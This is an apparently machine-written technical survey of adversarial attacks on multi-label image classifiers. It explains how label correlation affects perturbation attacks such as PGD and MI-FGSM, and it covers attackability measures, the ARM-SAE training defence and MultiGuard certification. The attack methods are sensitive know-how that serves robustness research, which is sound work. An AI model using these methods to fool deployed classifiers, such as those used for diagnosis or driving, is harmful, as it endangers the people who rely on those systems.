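# Label correlation in adversarial attacks on multi-label image classifiers

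## Multi-label classifiers, label correlation and adversarial perturbations

A multi-label image classifier, today almost always a neural network, decides separately whether each label on a fixed list applies to an image. For a street photograph, it might mark "person", "car" and "bicycle" as present and the other 77 labels as absent. Typical uses are disease diagnosis, autonomous driving and recommendation. An adversarial attack on such a classifier is a change to the image, too small for a person to notice, computed to make some of the answers wrong.

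The labels in a multi-label classifier are correlated. "Bicycle" and "person" often apply to the same photograph, a bicycle is by definition a wheeled vehicle, and the network learns other correlations in training. An adversarial perturbation that pushes one label's score across its decision threshold therefore tends to change other labels' scores too, which sometimes helps the attacker and sometimes reveals the attack.

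### Scores, sigmoids and thresholds

The network ends in one number per label. Write f_c(x) for the score of label c on image x; it can be any real number. The sigmoid function squeezes the score into a probability,

p_c = σ(f_c(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f_c(x))),

and a threshold, usually 0.5, turns the probability into an answer. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of exactly zero, so the images with f_c(x) = 0 form the decision boundary of label c. A label flip means that the image has crossed this boundary. A classifier with 80 labels has 80 such boundaries running through the same space of images.

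Developers train the network on images whose labels they know, with y_c = 1 for a present label and y_c = 0 for an absent one. They adjust its weights to lower the binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ_c ( y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c) ).

For a label that is present, the loss is about 0.1 when the predicted probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Each label adds a term to the loss that depends only on its own score. The derivative of the loss with respect to that score is p_c − y_c, which matters later because attacks use the same loss.

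A single-label classifier computes the same kind of scores but passes them through a softmax, which divides exp(f_c) by the sum of exp(f_k) over all classes k. The outputs add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest output. Suppose the scores are 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and −1 for "car". Softmax gives "dog" 0.71 and "cat" 0.26. If an attacker lowers only the dog score, to −2, "cat" rises to 0.84 and becomes the prediction, although its score is still 1. With sigmoids, the same attack lowers "dog" from 0.88 to 0.12 and leaves "cat" at 0.73.

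Labels compete in the single-label case, where turning one off turns another on, but not in the multi-label case. In *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar take this as the main difference between the two problems. An attack on one label may change none, some or all of the others. In their example, an attack that turns off "pedestrian" also turns on "bike" and "stop sign" and turns off "road". A multi-label classifier also has far more possible outputs. With 20 labels it can give 2^20 different answers, a little over a million, compared with 20 for a single-label classifier.

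The network computes all the scores from the same pixels and, in most designs, from the same intermediate features. This links labels such as "pedestrian" and "road", even though the sigmoid is applied to each score separately.

### Three kinds of label correlation

Researchers use "label correlation" for at least three different things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from sliding between them.

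Co-occurrence is how often two labels appear together in a dataset's images. Counting it doesn't require training a network. The relationship is usually asymmetric. For example, if nearly every photograph of a surfboard also shows a person, the probability of "person" given "surfboard" is close to one, but the probability of "surfboard" given "person" is small.

A semantic relation between labels holds because of what the words mean, regardless of which images a dataset contains. For example, a bicycle is a wheeled vehicle, and a wheeled vehicle is a vehicle. Researchers store such relations in a knowledge graph, whose nodes are labels and whose links mean "is a kind of". Mahmood and Elhamifar draw theirs mostly from WordNet, a lexical database of English that records broader and narrower terms for each noun.

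The learned correlation between two labels is how far a particular trained classifier's score for one label moves when someone perturbs the image to change the other. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel estimates it by attacking one label at a time and averaging the shift in confidence for every other label over 100 images. If an attack on "fork" also lowers the confidence in "knife", the two labels have a positive learned correlation in that network. A different network trained on the same images might give a different figure.

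Labels can co-occur often without either implying the other. "Person" and "car" often appear together in street scenes, but car parks without people and portraits without cars are both ordinary photographs. Labels can also be semantically related without having a co-occurrence count. Every car is a vehicle, but Pascal VOC, a standard dataset with 20 labels, has no "vehicle" label, so Mahmood and Elhamifar had to add 15 abstract classes before their graph could include the relation. "Aeroplane" and "boat" are both vehicles and are close together in the graph, though few photographs contain both.

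The distinction matters to an attacker because a defender can treat contradictory predictions, which break a semantic relation, quite differently from predictions that are merely unusual because they break a co-occurrence pattern.

A network can learn label correlations even if its loss has a separate term for each label. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one way this happens in a network that summarises each image as a single feature vector and stores one classifier vector per label. A label's score is high when its classifier vector points the same way as the feature vector. Training images with only a cat or only a dog push the two labels' classifier vectors apart, but the feature vector of an image with both must lie close to both classifier vectors, which draws them together. When Zhu and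 colleagues plotted features and classifiers trained on the MS-COCO dataset, the classifiers sat away from the centres of their own single-label clusters, shifted towards the images with combined labels. Correlated labels can therefore end up with partly aligned decision boundaries.

The survey also describes contextual bias, which appears even without an attacker. A classifier may give a high score to an absent object because the objects that usually occur with it are present, or a low score to a present object because the setting is unusual. Part of what the network uses as evidence for a label is evidence for other labels that often occur with it. Learned correlation should therefore follow co-occurrence to some extent, but this isn't guaranteed, and contextual bias gives even less reason to expect learned correlation to follow semantic relations.

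### Perturbations, budgets and gradients

An attack replaces the image x with x + e, where e is the perturbation. The perturbation budget ε limits its size so that ‖e‖_p ≤ ε, where p specifies the norm. For p = ∞ the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and for p = 2 it is the Euclidean length over all pixel values. The ∞-norm is the usual choice. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the budget ε = 0.01, which Mahmood and Elhamifar use for their main comparisons, allows each value to change by about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Budgets under different norms are not comparable. For example, a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels has about 600,000 values, and changing all of them by 0.01 gives a Euclidean length of about 7.8.

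Such small steps have large effects because there are so many of them. Let g_c be the gradient of the score f_c with respect to the pixels, the list of how fast the score rises as each pixel value rises. For a small perturbation,

f_c(x + e) ≈ f_c(x) + g_c · e.

Under an ∞-norm budget, the perturbation e = −ε · sign(g_c) lowers the score of label c the most. It moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score, which then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The same step changes the score of another label b by about −ε · g_b · sign(g_c), so if the two gradients mostly agree in sign, the score of b falls too. To first order, this change in the score of b is the learned correlation between the two labels at that image.

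Computing g_c requires access to the network's parameters. Attacks that assume this access are called white-box attacks, and most work on multi-label attacks is in this setting. A black-box attacker must rely on queries or on perturbations computed on another network.

The single step above, applied to a loss in place of one score, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). One step is crude, since gradients change as the image moves, so stronger attacks take many small ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats

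x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) ),

where α is the step size and Π pulls each pixel value back into the range from x − ε to x + ε (and into the range from 0 to 1) whenever a step has left it. Mahmood and Elhamifar build on AutoPGD, a version that sets the step size automatically. MI-FGSM, the starting point of van Thiel's attacks, adds momentum. It keeps a running direction m, updates it as m_(t+1) = μ · m_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖_1, and steps along the sign of m. The factor μ sets how much of the old direction survives, which stops the attack from zigzagging when successive gradients disagree.

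An attack can either increase the loss on the current labels, as Mahmood and Elhamifar do, or decrease the loss towards the flipped labels, as van Thiel does. For one label, both push the score in the same direction. With several labels, the two methods weight the labels differently, because the gradient of the loss is the sum of (p_c − y_c) · g_c over the labels under attack, and each label's weight therefore depends on its current probability. For a present label at p = 0.98, the weight is only 0.02 when the attack increases the loss on "present", but 0.98 when it decreases the loss towards "absent". Once the probability has dropped to 0.1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The first method thus gives much of the weight to labels that have already flipped, while the second favours labels that are furthest from flipping. Neither is obviously desirable when the perturbation budget is tight, and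 van Thiel makes the related point that the loss function determines which labels the attack prioritises.

### What the attacker is trying to do

An attacker of a single-label classifier wants either any wrong class or one particular wrong class. Attacks on multi-label classifiers need more specification, and later work has mostly followed the definitions in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019). A non-targeted attack succeeds if any label is wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a set A of labels to flip and a set B of labels to keep, and all other labels can change or stay the same. The attacker doesn't need to specify new values for the labels in A because each label is binary.

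Song and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose image must avoid the spam label but keep the scenery label, so that a recommendation system shows it to people who like scenery. Keeping the scenery label matters as much as changing the spam label. The researchers also mention a benign use: an administrator could perturb pictures so that outside classifiers can't detect sensitive attributes in them.

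Mahmood and Elhamifar's target set Ω corresponds to A. Of the attacks they compare with their own, MLA-U ignores the labels outside Ω, and MLA-C is meant to keep all of them unchanged.

Van Thiel studies a different goal, to flip as many labels as possible within the budget. Formally, the attack maximises the number of labels whose thresholded prediction on x + e differs from that on x, subject to ‖e‖_∞ ≤ ε. Every flip counts equally, and no label has to stay unchanged. Mahmood and Elhamifar also cite work with a third goal, to hide every label present in the image. This is a much smaller task than maximising flips. An MS-COCO image has about three present labels out of 80, so hiding them takes about three flips, all from present to absent, while most of the flips in a maximum-flip attack have to come from the 77 or so absent labels.

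Learned label correlation affects these goals differently. It helps an attacker who wants to flip many labels when one perturbation moves several of them in the wanted direction. An attacker who wants to flip the labels in set A and keep those in set B has a harder task if a label in A is strongly correlated with one in B, because a perturbation that flips the first may also move the second. Hiding every label violates none of the semantic relations in the knowledge graph, though a defender might be suspicious if a street photograph received no labels.

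Attacks also differ in whether they fix a limit on the perturbation's size or fix the outcome. Song and colleagues fix the outcome and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. Van Thiel objects that their methods give no explicit control over the perturbation's size and leave visible marks when many labels must be flipped, and so fixes the size limit, ε, first. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which was fixed.

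### The datasets

Most of the experiments use one or more of four collections of photographs. The image counts below come from Zhu and colleagues. The averages for Pascal VOC and MS-COCO come from *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026), and the NUS-WIDE average comes from *Multi-label Classification with Panoptic Context Aggregation Networks* (2025).

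| Dataset | Labels | Training images | Evaluation images | Average labels per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 20 | 5,011 | 4,952 | 1.4 |
| MS-COCO 2014 | 80 | 82,081 | 40,137 | 2.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | 81 | 150,000 | 59,347 | 2.4 |
| OpenImages (v6) | 9,600 | 9,000,000 | 125,436 | – |

Pascal VOC covers everyday objects such as people, cars, dogs and sofas. Its images have an average of 1.4 labels each, so at least 60% of them must have only one label (assuming none has zero), and a network has rather little co-occurrence to learn from. Mahmood and Elhamifar add abstract classes to this dataset, for a total of 35 labels.

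MS-COCO shows objects in cluttered everyday scenes and is the most popular benchmark for multi-label classification. Its test annotations aren't public, so researchers evaluate on the validation set.

NUS-WIDE consists of Flickr images labelled with objects and with concepts such as "ocean" and "grass". Papers split the dataset differently. *Multi-label Classification with Panoptic Context Aggregation Networks* tests on 107,859 images and *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) on 83,898, so small differences between papers' results on this dataset are unreliable. Mahmood and Elhamifar count 80 original labels and add 36 abstract ones, for a total of 116.

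OpenImages is much larger. An attack that must keep all non-target labels fixed has to control thousands of them, compared with fewer than 20 on Pascal VOC. The ground truth is also patchier, because people have checked only some of the labels and machines generated others. OpenImages has an official class hierarchy, so nobody has to build a knowledge graph for it.

### The models, and how old they are

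The simplest design is binary relevance, which treats each label as a separate yes-or-no problem. The strict form trains one classifier per label. Deep networks usually share one backbone, the large part that turns pixels into features, and give each label its own output. This design has no component for modelling relations between labels, but the outputs can still reflect correlations learned in the shared features.

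ML-GCN (2019) is the clearest example of a model that represents label relations explicitly. It estimates from the training labels how likely label j is when label i is present, sets every value below a threshold to zero and the others to one, and uses the result as a graph. Each label starts as a word vector. A graph convolutional network then mixes each label's vector with those of its neighbours, giving weight 1 − p to the label itself and dividing p among the neighbours, where p is a fixed setting, not a probability. The network outputs one classifier vector per label, so the classifiers depend on label co-occurrence by design. The model multiplies each vector with the image features to get that label's score.

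ASL (2021) is a loss function, though in attack papers "ASL" usually means a convolutional network trained with it. In a typical image nearly all labels are absent, and under plain binary cross-entropy they outweigh the few present ones in the loss. ASL reduces the contribution of absent labels and removes it entirely once their predicted probability is low enough. It does not model relations between labels.

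Query2Label (2021) gives each label a learnable query vector. The query uses attention, which weights parts of the input by relevance, to gather the image features that bear on its label. The queries can also exchange information, so the model can learn label relations, although they are not specified in advance. ML-Decoder (2023) is a lighter, related model that handles thousands of labels by using a limited number of group queries, each serving many labels. It removes the exchange between queries, but *Med-AR* (2026), a paper on chest X-rays, still credits it with modelling label dependencies and co-occurrence. Any such modelling would have to come from the shared queries and features. Of the models in this group, only ML-GCN has label relations explicitly built in.

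The usual accuracy metric is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the scores for each label rank images with the label above images without it, averaged over labels. On MS-COCO, *Multi-label Classification with Panoptic Context Aggregation Networks* lists ML-GCN at 83.0, ASL at 86.6, Query2Label at 91.3 and its own model, PanCAN, at 92.2. Much of this improvement comes from bigger backbones rather than better handling of labels. With the same ResNet-101 backbone and image size as ML-GCN, Query2Label scores 84.9, which reduces its lead from 8.3 points to 1.9. On that backbone at a larger image size, PanCAN leads Query2Label by 0.4 points. Reported values also vary between papers, and *Semantic-Aware Representation Learning via Conditional Transport for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2025) lists ASL at 85.0.

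The ADDS model exceeded the newest figure, reaching 93.5 in *Open Vocabulary Multi-Label Classification with Dual-Modal Decoder on Aligned Visual-Textual Features* (2022) with a large vision transformer and very large input images. At the same input resolution, it scored 2.0 points higher than ML-Decoder. On accuracy alone, then, ML-GCN is clearly dated, but Query2Label and ML-Decoder with strong backbones are still within two or three points of the best of these results. *Med-AR*, from September 2026, still uses ML-Decoder as its output stage.

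The larger change, described by Zhu and colleagues, is a turn towards networks pretrained on images paired with text, above all CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in one common space. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* starts from CLIP on Pascal VOC, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. *Efficiently Disentangling CLIP for Multi-Object Perception* (2025) trains only 0.4 million parameters and reaches 85.3 on MS-COCO, which is not a record. In such models a label is a piece of text, and its position relative to other labels depends partly on how people write about things and partly on which objects appear together in photographs. The correlations these models learn may therefore come from a different mix of sources than those in ML-GCN or ASL, and results on the older models may not carry over.

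## Theory: how correlated labels share decision boundaries

With two labels and linear scores, simple geometry gives exactly how much the overlap between the labels' gradients saves or costs an attacker.

### The two-label case

Suppose two labels are both present and their scores are linear in the pixels, with gradients g_1 and g_2 of length one. Let ρ = g_1 · g_2, the cosine of the angle between them. Because the gradients have length one, a label's score is also the image's distance from that label's boundary, which is called the margin. The attacker looks for the shortest perturbation e, in Euclidean length, that lowers the first score by a and the second by b:

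g_1 · e = −a, g_2 · e = −b.

Any part of e perpendicular to both gradients adds length without changing either score, so the best perturbation has the form e = −(s g_1 + t g_2). Substituting this gives s + ρt = a and ρs + t = b, hence s = (a − ρb)/(1 − ρ²) and t = (b − ρa)/(1 − ρ²). The squared length of e is sa + tb, so

‖e‖_2 = √( (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²) ).

The table gives the cost of four attacks when every label to be flipped has a margin of 1.

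| Attack | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip both present labels | 1.41 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Flip one, hold the other's score exactly | 1.00 | 1.67 | 3.20 |
| Flip one, let the other's score fall by at most 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| Flip one present and one absent label | 1.41 | 3.16 | 6.32 |

When the gradients of two labels align, flipping both labels takes a smaller perturbation, and flipping only one can take a larger one. The increase depends on the second label's margin and on whether the attack must preserve only the label or its exact score. At a cosine similarity of ρ = 0.8, suppose the smallest perturbation that flips the first label, ignoring the second, has length 1. It lowers the second label's score by 0.8. If the second label's margin is above 0.8, that label doesn't flip, and the attack needs no extra length. If the margin is 0.5, the same perturbation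 flips both labels, and preserving the second requires a length of 1.12. Attacks based on gradient projection hold the second score constant, which requires a length of 1.67 and is often stricter than necessary to preserve the label.

The last row of the table shows that the direction of the flips matters. Lowering one score while raising the other works against the alignment and requires three times as much perturbation as lowering both. If y_1 and y_2 are +1 for a present label and −1 for an absent one, then y_1 y_2 ρ, rather than ρ alone, determines whether a small perturbation can flip both labels.

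With more labels, even weak alignment helps an attacker flip all of them. If m labels all have margin 1 and every pair has cosine ρ, flipping all of them requires a perturbation of norm √( m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ). For 20 labels, this is 4.47 at ρ = 0 but only 2.04 at ρ = 0.2. Flipping one label while holding the other 19 scores exactly requires a norm of just 1.09 at ρ = 0.2, so correlation this weak makes isolated flips only slightly harder.

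These figures hold for linear scores and Euclidean length. For a neural network, they are only a local approximation. Under an ∞-norm budget, the agreement in sign between the gradients, weighted by their size, replaces the cosine, but the tradeoff between flipping labels together and flipping one alone has the same cause.

### Attackability: how many labels one perturbation can flip

Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, turn the question of joint flips into a measure of a whole classifier. For an image x with true labels y_j = ±1 and scores h_j, they define

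C*(x) = max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of the number of labels j with y_j ≠ sgn h_j(x + r).

For a given image, each set of labels T has a smallest perturbation that flips exactly the labels in T. C* is the number of labels in the largest set whose smallest perturbation fits the budget. Attackability is the average of C* over images.

The search is hard because there are 2^m sets of labels, and the perturbation needed to flip a set can't be determined from the sizes needed to flip each label alone. If the boundaries were linear and perpendicular, the squared sizes would add up, and the attacker could flip labels in order of increasing margin until the perturbation budget ran out. This method fails when boundaries are aligned, since a label with a large margin may need almost no extra perturbation once labels with similarly aligned boundaries have flipped. Yang and colleagues classify the general problem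 as an NP-hard mixed-integer problem, for which exact methods such as branch-and-bound take exponential time in the worst case.

A greedy search builds the set of labels to attack by starting with none and adding one at a time. At each step, a plain version would run a targeted attack for every remaining label and keep the one that increases the perturbation least. With 20 labels, building a set of ten this way takes 164 attacks. Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE) replaces these trials with an estimate, the ratio |h_j| / ‖∇h_j‖ at the current perturbed image, which is label j's approximate distance from its boundary. It picks from the labels with the smallest ratios, runs one attack on the enlarged set, and repeats, so ten labels take nine attacks. Label correlation affects the choice because attacking one label can change another's distance. In the two-label example, attacking the first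 label cuts the second one's distance from 1 to 0.2, which makes the second label the leading candidate to add next.

Yang and colleagues also give a guarantee, which looks less secure. Their objective is the number of flipped labels minus the squared length of the perturbation, and they argue that a randomised greedy search reaches at least a quarter of its best value. The argument replaces the scores with first-order approximations and requires the objective to be submodular, meaning that a label adds less to a large set than to a small one. The extra squared length needed to flip a label must therefore never shrink because others have already flipped. Aligned labels violate this condition. At ρ = 0.8, flipping either label alone takes a squared length of 1 and flipping both takes 1.11, so the second label adds only 0.11 once the first has flipped. If the objective uses the perturbation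 needed to flip every label in a set, the guarantee seems to fail in exactly the case where correlation helps the attacker.

The measurements are still valid because any set of labels that GASE flips within the budget is a real attack, so its count is a lower bound on attackability. In the experiments, GASE flipped about as many labels as the plain greedy search, and clearly more than picking labels at random, ranking them once by how hard each is to flip on its own, or increasing the total loss. The advantage over ranking labels once is informative because that method ignores how flipping one label changes the difficulty of flipping the next.

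### A bound on adversarial risk

In a second paper the same researchers ask what makes one classifier more attackable than another. Yang, Han and Zhang (2021), in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*, study linear scores h_j(x) = w_j · x trained with the hinge loss, which charges each label max{0, 1 − y_j h_j(x)}. The adversarial risk R(ε) is the expected loss on new data after the worst perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε. Their theorem bounds it by

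R(ε) ≤ R_train(ε) + √( (2/n) · CMI · E[ sup_W ( ℓ(W, z) + C_(W,z) · ε )² ] ),

where n is the number of training examples, z is an example with its labels, ℓ is its ordinary loss, and the supremum runs over all weights W that training might produce. The training risk under attack, R_train(ε), is at most the ordinary training risk plus a term proportional to ε · C_(W,z). Three factors therefore drive the bound:

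- The budget ε. A stronger attacker causes more loss.
- CMI, the conditional mutual information between the training data and the learned classifier. Imagine drawing n pairs of examples and training on one from each pair, chosen at random. CMI is the amount of information that the finished weights carry about which examples were chosen. A classifier that memorises its data has a high CMI and a potentially large gap between training and test performance.
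- The transfer term C_(W,z) = max ‖ Σ_j b_j y_j w_j ‖_2, where the maximum is over all ways of setting each b_j to 0 or 1.

The transfer term comes from bounding the total loss that one perturbation can add across labels. A perturbation r lowers the signed score y_j h_j by −y_j w_j · r, and the hinge loss of label j rises by at most that amount. Summed over the labels that the perturbation hurts, this bound is −r · Σ b_j y_j w_j, which is at most ε times the length of the sum. The sum is longer when the signed weight vectors y_j w_j point in more similar directions, so one perturbation can cause more loss. For two present labels with weight vectors of length one, C is 1.41 at ρ = 0 and 1.90 at ρ = 0.8. For weight vectors of given lengths, C is largest when every pair of signed vectors has cosine 1.

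In this account, attack noise transfers between labels j and k when y_j y_k cos(w_j, w_k) is large on average. This average depends on how often the two labels match in the data, meaning both are present or both are absent, and on how closely the classifier's weights for them align. Labels can match often even if they never occur together. On Pascal VOC, an average label applies to about 7% of images. Two independent labels with that frequency match 87% of the time, nearly always because both are absent, and the average of y_j y_k is 0.74. Any positive alignment between their weights then helps an attacker switch both on.

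### Penalising transfer during training

The transfer term ignores how far an image is from each boundary and looks only at the final linear layer. To cover whole networks, Yang and colleagues define a soft attackability estimator (SAE):

φ(x) = max over b_j ∈ {0, 1} of ‖ Σ_j b_j ∇h_j(x) / h_j(x) ‖_2.

Each vector in the sum has length ‖∇h_j‖ / |h_j|, the inverse of the approximate distance to label j's boundary. The estimator is large when many boundaries are close and lie in the same direction. It needs no budget, unlike GASE, and a greedy search computes it from one gradient per label.

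The training method ARM-SAE adds the average of this estimator, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary loss. The researchers multiply each gradient by y_j and replace the denominator with max(exp(y_j h_j), 0.01), because the original version would do little to correct mistakes. These changes penalise labels with small margins more heavily, and misclassified labels most heavily. Two simplified versions serve as controls. ARM-Single adds up a separate gradient penalty for each label and ignores the gradients' directions, and ARM-Primal penalises only C_(W,z) in the last layer.

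The experiments used three datasets: Creepware, with 966 surveillance apps and 16 labels; Pascal VOC 2012, with 17,125 photographs and 20 labels; and Planet, with 40,479 satellite images and 17 labels. The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM) for the apps and the convolutional network Inception-V3 for the images. The performance measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Micro F1 pools all labels, while macro F1 averages over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The table shows micro F1 under attack at the smaller of the two budgets tested.

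| Training method | Creepware (ε = 0.05) | VOC 2012 (ε = 0.1) | Planet (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on weight size (L2) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Nuclear-norm penalty | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| ARM-Single | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| ARM-Primal | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| ARM-SAE | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The most useful comparison is between ARM-SAE and ARM-Single, since both penalise large gradients near the boundary but only ARM-SAE also penalises their alignment. ARM-SAE scores higher by 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05 on the three datasets, which suggests that reducing transfer between labels helps beyond making each label more stable. The defence is still modest, because at the larger attack budgets, which for images are ten times the smaller ones, ARM-SAE scored 0.30 on VOC 2012 and 0.13 on Planet, compared with clean baselines of 0.83 and 0.82.

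The check of the estimator itself is weaker. It used five classifiers per dataset, trained with increasing regularisation, and SAE ranked them in the same order as GASE every time. But any quantity that falls steadily with regularisation would have produced the same perfect rank correlation.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found a similar mechanism across networks rather than across labels. Adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar parts of the input, and plain PGD perturbations transferred between them about as well as those from an attack designed for transfer. This supports the general idea that shared sensitivity makes attacks transfer, but it is only an analogy for labels within one network.

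### Does learning correlations make a classifier vulnerable?

Yang and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their bound. Learning the correlations between labels, they argue, improves accuracy on clean images but makes the classifier easier to attack. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A classifier that captures the correlation between two labels aligns their decision boundaries.
2. Aligned weight vectors carry less independent information, which lowers CMI and so improves accuracy on new data.
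3. Aligned weight vectors increase the transfer term C.
4. A larger C means a higher adversarial risk.

Only the third step is fully proved, and only for linear scores with weight vectors of fixed length. The researchers say their conclusion extends to feed-forward networks but do not prove that it does.

The first step is plausible but not necessary. A network could recognise forks only from fork pixels and knives only from knife pixels, and the gradients for the two labels would then barely overlap, even though the labels often occur together. The gradients align to the extent that the network uses the same evidence for both labels, which has to be measured. The measured correlation matrices appear later.

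The second step relies on CMI being at most the entropy of the weights plus the entropy of the data. Alignment can lower the entropy of the weights, but CMI need not fall when its upper bound does. The fourth step has the same weakness, since the risk need not rise when its upper bound does. The two-label formula is a firmer basis for the fourth step because it gives the actual perturbation size needed to flip both labels, which decreases with alignment when the two labels flip in compatible directions.

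The two papers agree more than their summaries suggest. The 2020 paper bounds adversarial risk for linear classifiers and feed-forward networks under a squared-error type of loss, and Yang and colleagues conclude that low-rank weight matrices make a classifier less attackable. Low rank means that the labels share a few directions, which resembles alignment. In the linear bound, however, the rank appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/√n and is the same with or without an attacker. The term that grows with the budget contains the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. For two weight vectors of length one, the spectral norm is √(1 + |ρ|), which rises from 1 to 1.34 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.8. Sharing directions between labels may therefore help generalisation, but it increases the part of the risk due to the attacker.

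Yang and colleagues tested the trade-off directly only on Creepware, training the SVM with increasing ARM-SAE weights and attacking it at ε = 0.05.

| λ | Mean alignment of weight vectors | Micro F1, clean | Micro F1, attacked | Macro F1, clean | Macro F1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 10^−7 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 10^−6 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
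| 10^−5 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10^−4 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The mean alignment includes each label's cosine of 1 with itself. The average absolute cosine between different labels, which excludes those entries, falls from about 0.18 to 0.06. As it falls, performance under attack improves and clean performance gets worse, as predicted. The drop in clean performance is much larger in macro F1, so rare labels seem to be affected most. This could be because the classifier had been using evidence for more common labels to predict rare ones, but it could also be an ordinary effect of strong regularisation.

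The experiment cannot separate these explanations because ARM-SAE changes the margins and the size of the gradients as well as the alignment. A better test would vary the cosines while keeping the margins fixed. The Creepware dataset is also small, and a linear model trained on its app descriptions and service signatures is quite different from an image network.

Other results suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness varies considerably. A nuclear-norm penalty, which limits the sum of a weight matrix's singular values, tends to lower both the matrix's rank and its size. The 2021 paper gives GASE counts for classifiers trained with this penalty, and the 2020 paper gives clean F1 scores for what appear to be the same models, since the baselines match.

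| Dataset and penalty | Labels flipped | Micro F1, clean | Macro F1, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware, none | 13.5 of 16 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Creepware, 0.001 | 6.9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Creepware, 0.01 | 4.3 of 16 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| VOC 2012, none | 10.8 of 20 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| VOC 2012, 0.01 | 8.5 of 20 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| VOC 2012, 0.1 | 4.9 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The budgets are 0.5 for Creepware and 10 for VOC 2012. On Creepware, a moderate penalty halves the number of flipped labels and lowers micro F1 by about one point and macro F1 by about four. Stronger penalties reduce F1 much more. At a macro F1 of 0.14, the classifier no longer recognises most labels, so its low attackability has little value.

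It is well supported that alignment makes labels easier to flip together, but not that accurate multi-label classifiers must be vulnerable because they learn correlations. The second claim also applies only to attacks that aim to flip as many labels as possible. When an attacker wants to flip one label and leave related labels unchanged, the two-label formula implies that strong alignment makes the classifier harder to attack.

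### Certified guarantees for sets of labels

GASE gives a lower bound on what an attacker can do, so a low count might only mean that the search missed a better attack. A certificate gives an upper bound on the damage from any attack within a given budget. Jia, Qu and Gong (2022) describe *MultiGuard* as the first certified defence for multi-label classifiers.

MultiGuard uses randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and uses an ordinary classifier to find the k′ most likely labels for each copy. The probability that label i is among the k′ labels for a noisy copy is p_i, and the smoothed classifier outputs the k labels with the largest p_i. If a perturbation has Euclidean length at most R, at least e of the image's true labels are guaranteed to be among the k output labels, though the guarantee doesn't specify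 which ones.

The guarantee is possible because a small shift of the image changes the distribution of noisy images only slightly. If an event has probability p under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a perturbation of length R can lower that probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and raise it to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. These bounds hold for any base classifier.

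An example with the default settings for Pascal VOC (k′ = 1, k = 3 and σ = 0.5) and a perturbation of length R = 0.5 shows why it helps to consider labels jointly. Suppose an image has two true labels with p = 0.45 each, and three absent labels share the remaining 0.10 equally. Considered separately, a true label could fall to 0.13, and an absent one could rise from 0.033 to 0.20. All three absent labels might then overtake both true ones and fill the top three places, so neither true label is guaranteed a place.

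But the base classifier outputs only one label per noisy image. It outputs one of the two true labels with probability 0.90, and an attack can reduce this to no lower than 0.61, so at least one of the two keeps a probability of 0.305 or more. The combined probability of the three absent labels can rise to at most 0.39, so the least likely of them has a probability of at most 0.13. At least one true label must therefore stay in the top three, but the same calculation cannot guarantee that both do. For larger k′, Jia and colleagues extend the argument by dividing the summed probabilities by k′.

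The MultiGuard paper tested its method on 500 images from each of three datasets, with base classifiers trained on noisy images with the ASL loss. On Pascal VOC 2007 at R = 0.5, MultiGuard certified 66.4% of the true labels on average, compared with 51.6% for an earlier certificate applied to each label separately. Certified precision, the guaranteed share of true labels among the three predicted, was 31.3%, compared with 24.3%. Without the joint terms, MultiGuard's results dropped to 48.8% and 23.6%, below those of the earlier certificate, so the whole advantage came from considering labels together.

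MultiGuard certifies labels jointly without using label correlation. The certificate depends only on the individual probabilities p_i and the constraint that they sum to k′. Two classifiers with the same p_i receive the same certificate, even if two labels always disappear together in one and never in the other. The certificate also does not guarantee that the predicted labels are semantically consistent, since "bicycle" could survive while "vehicle" drops out.

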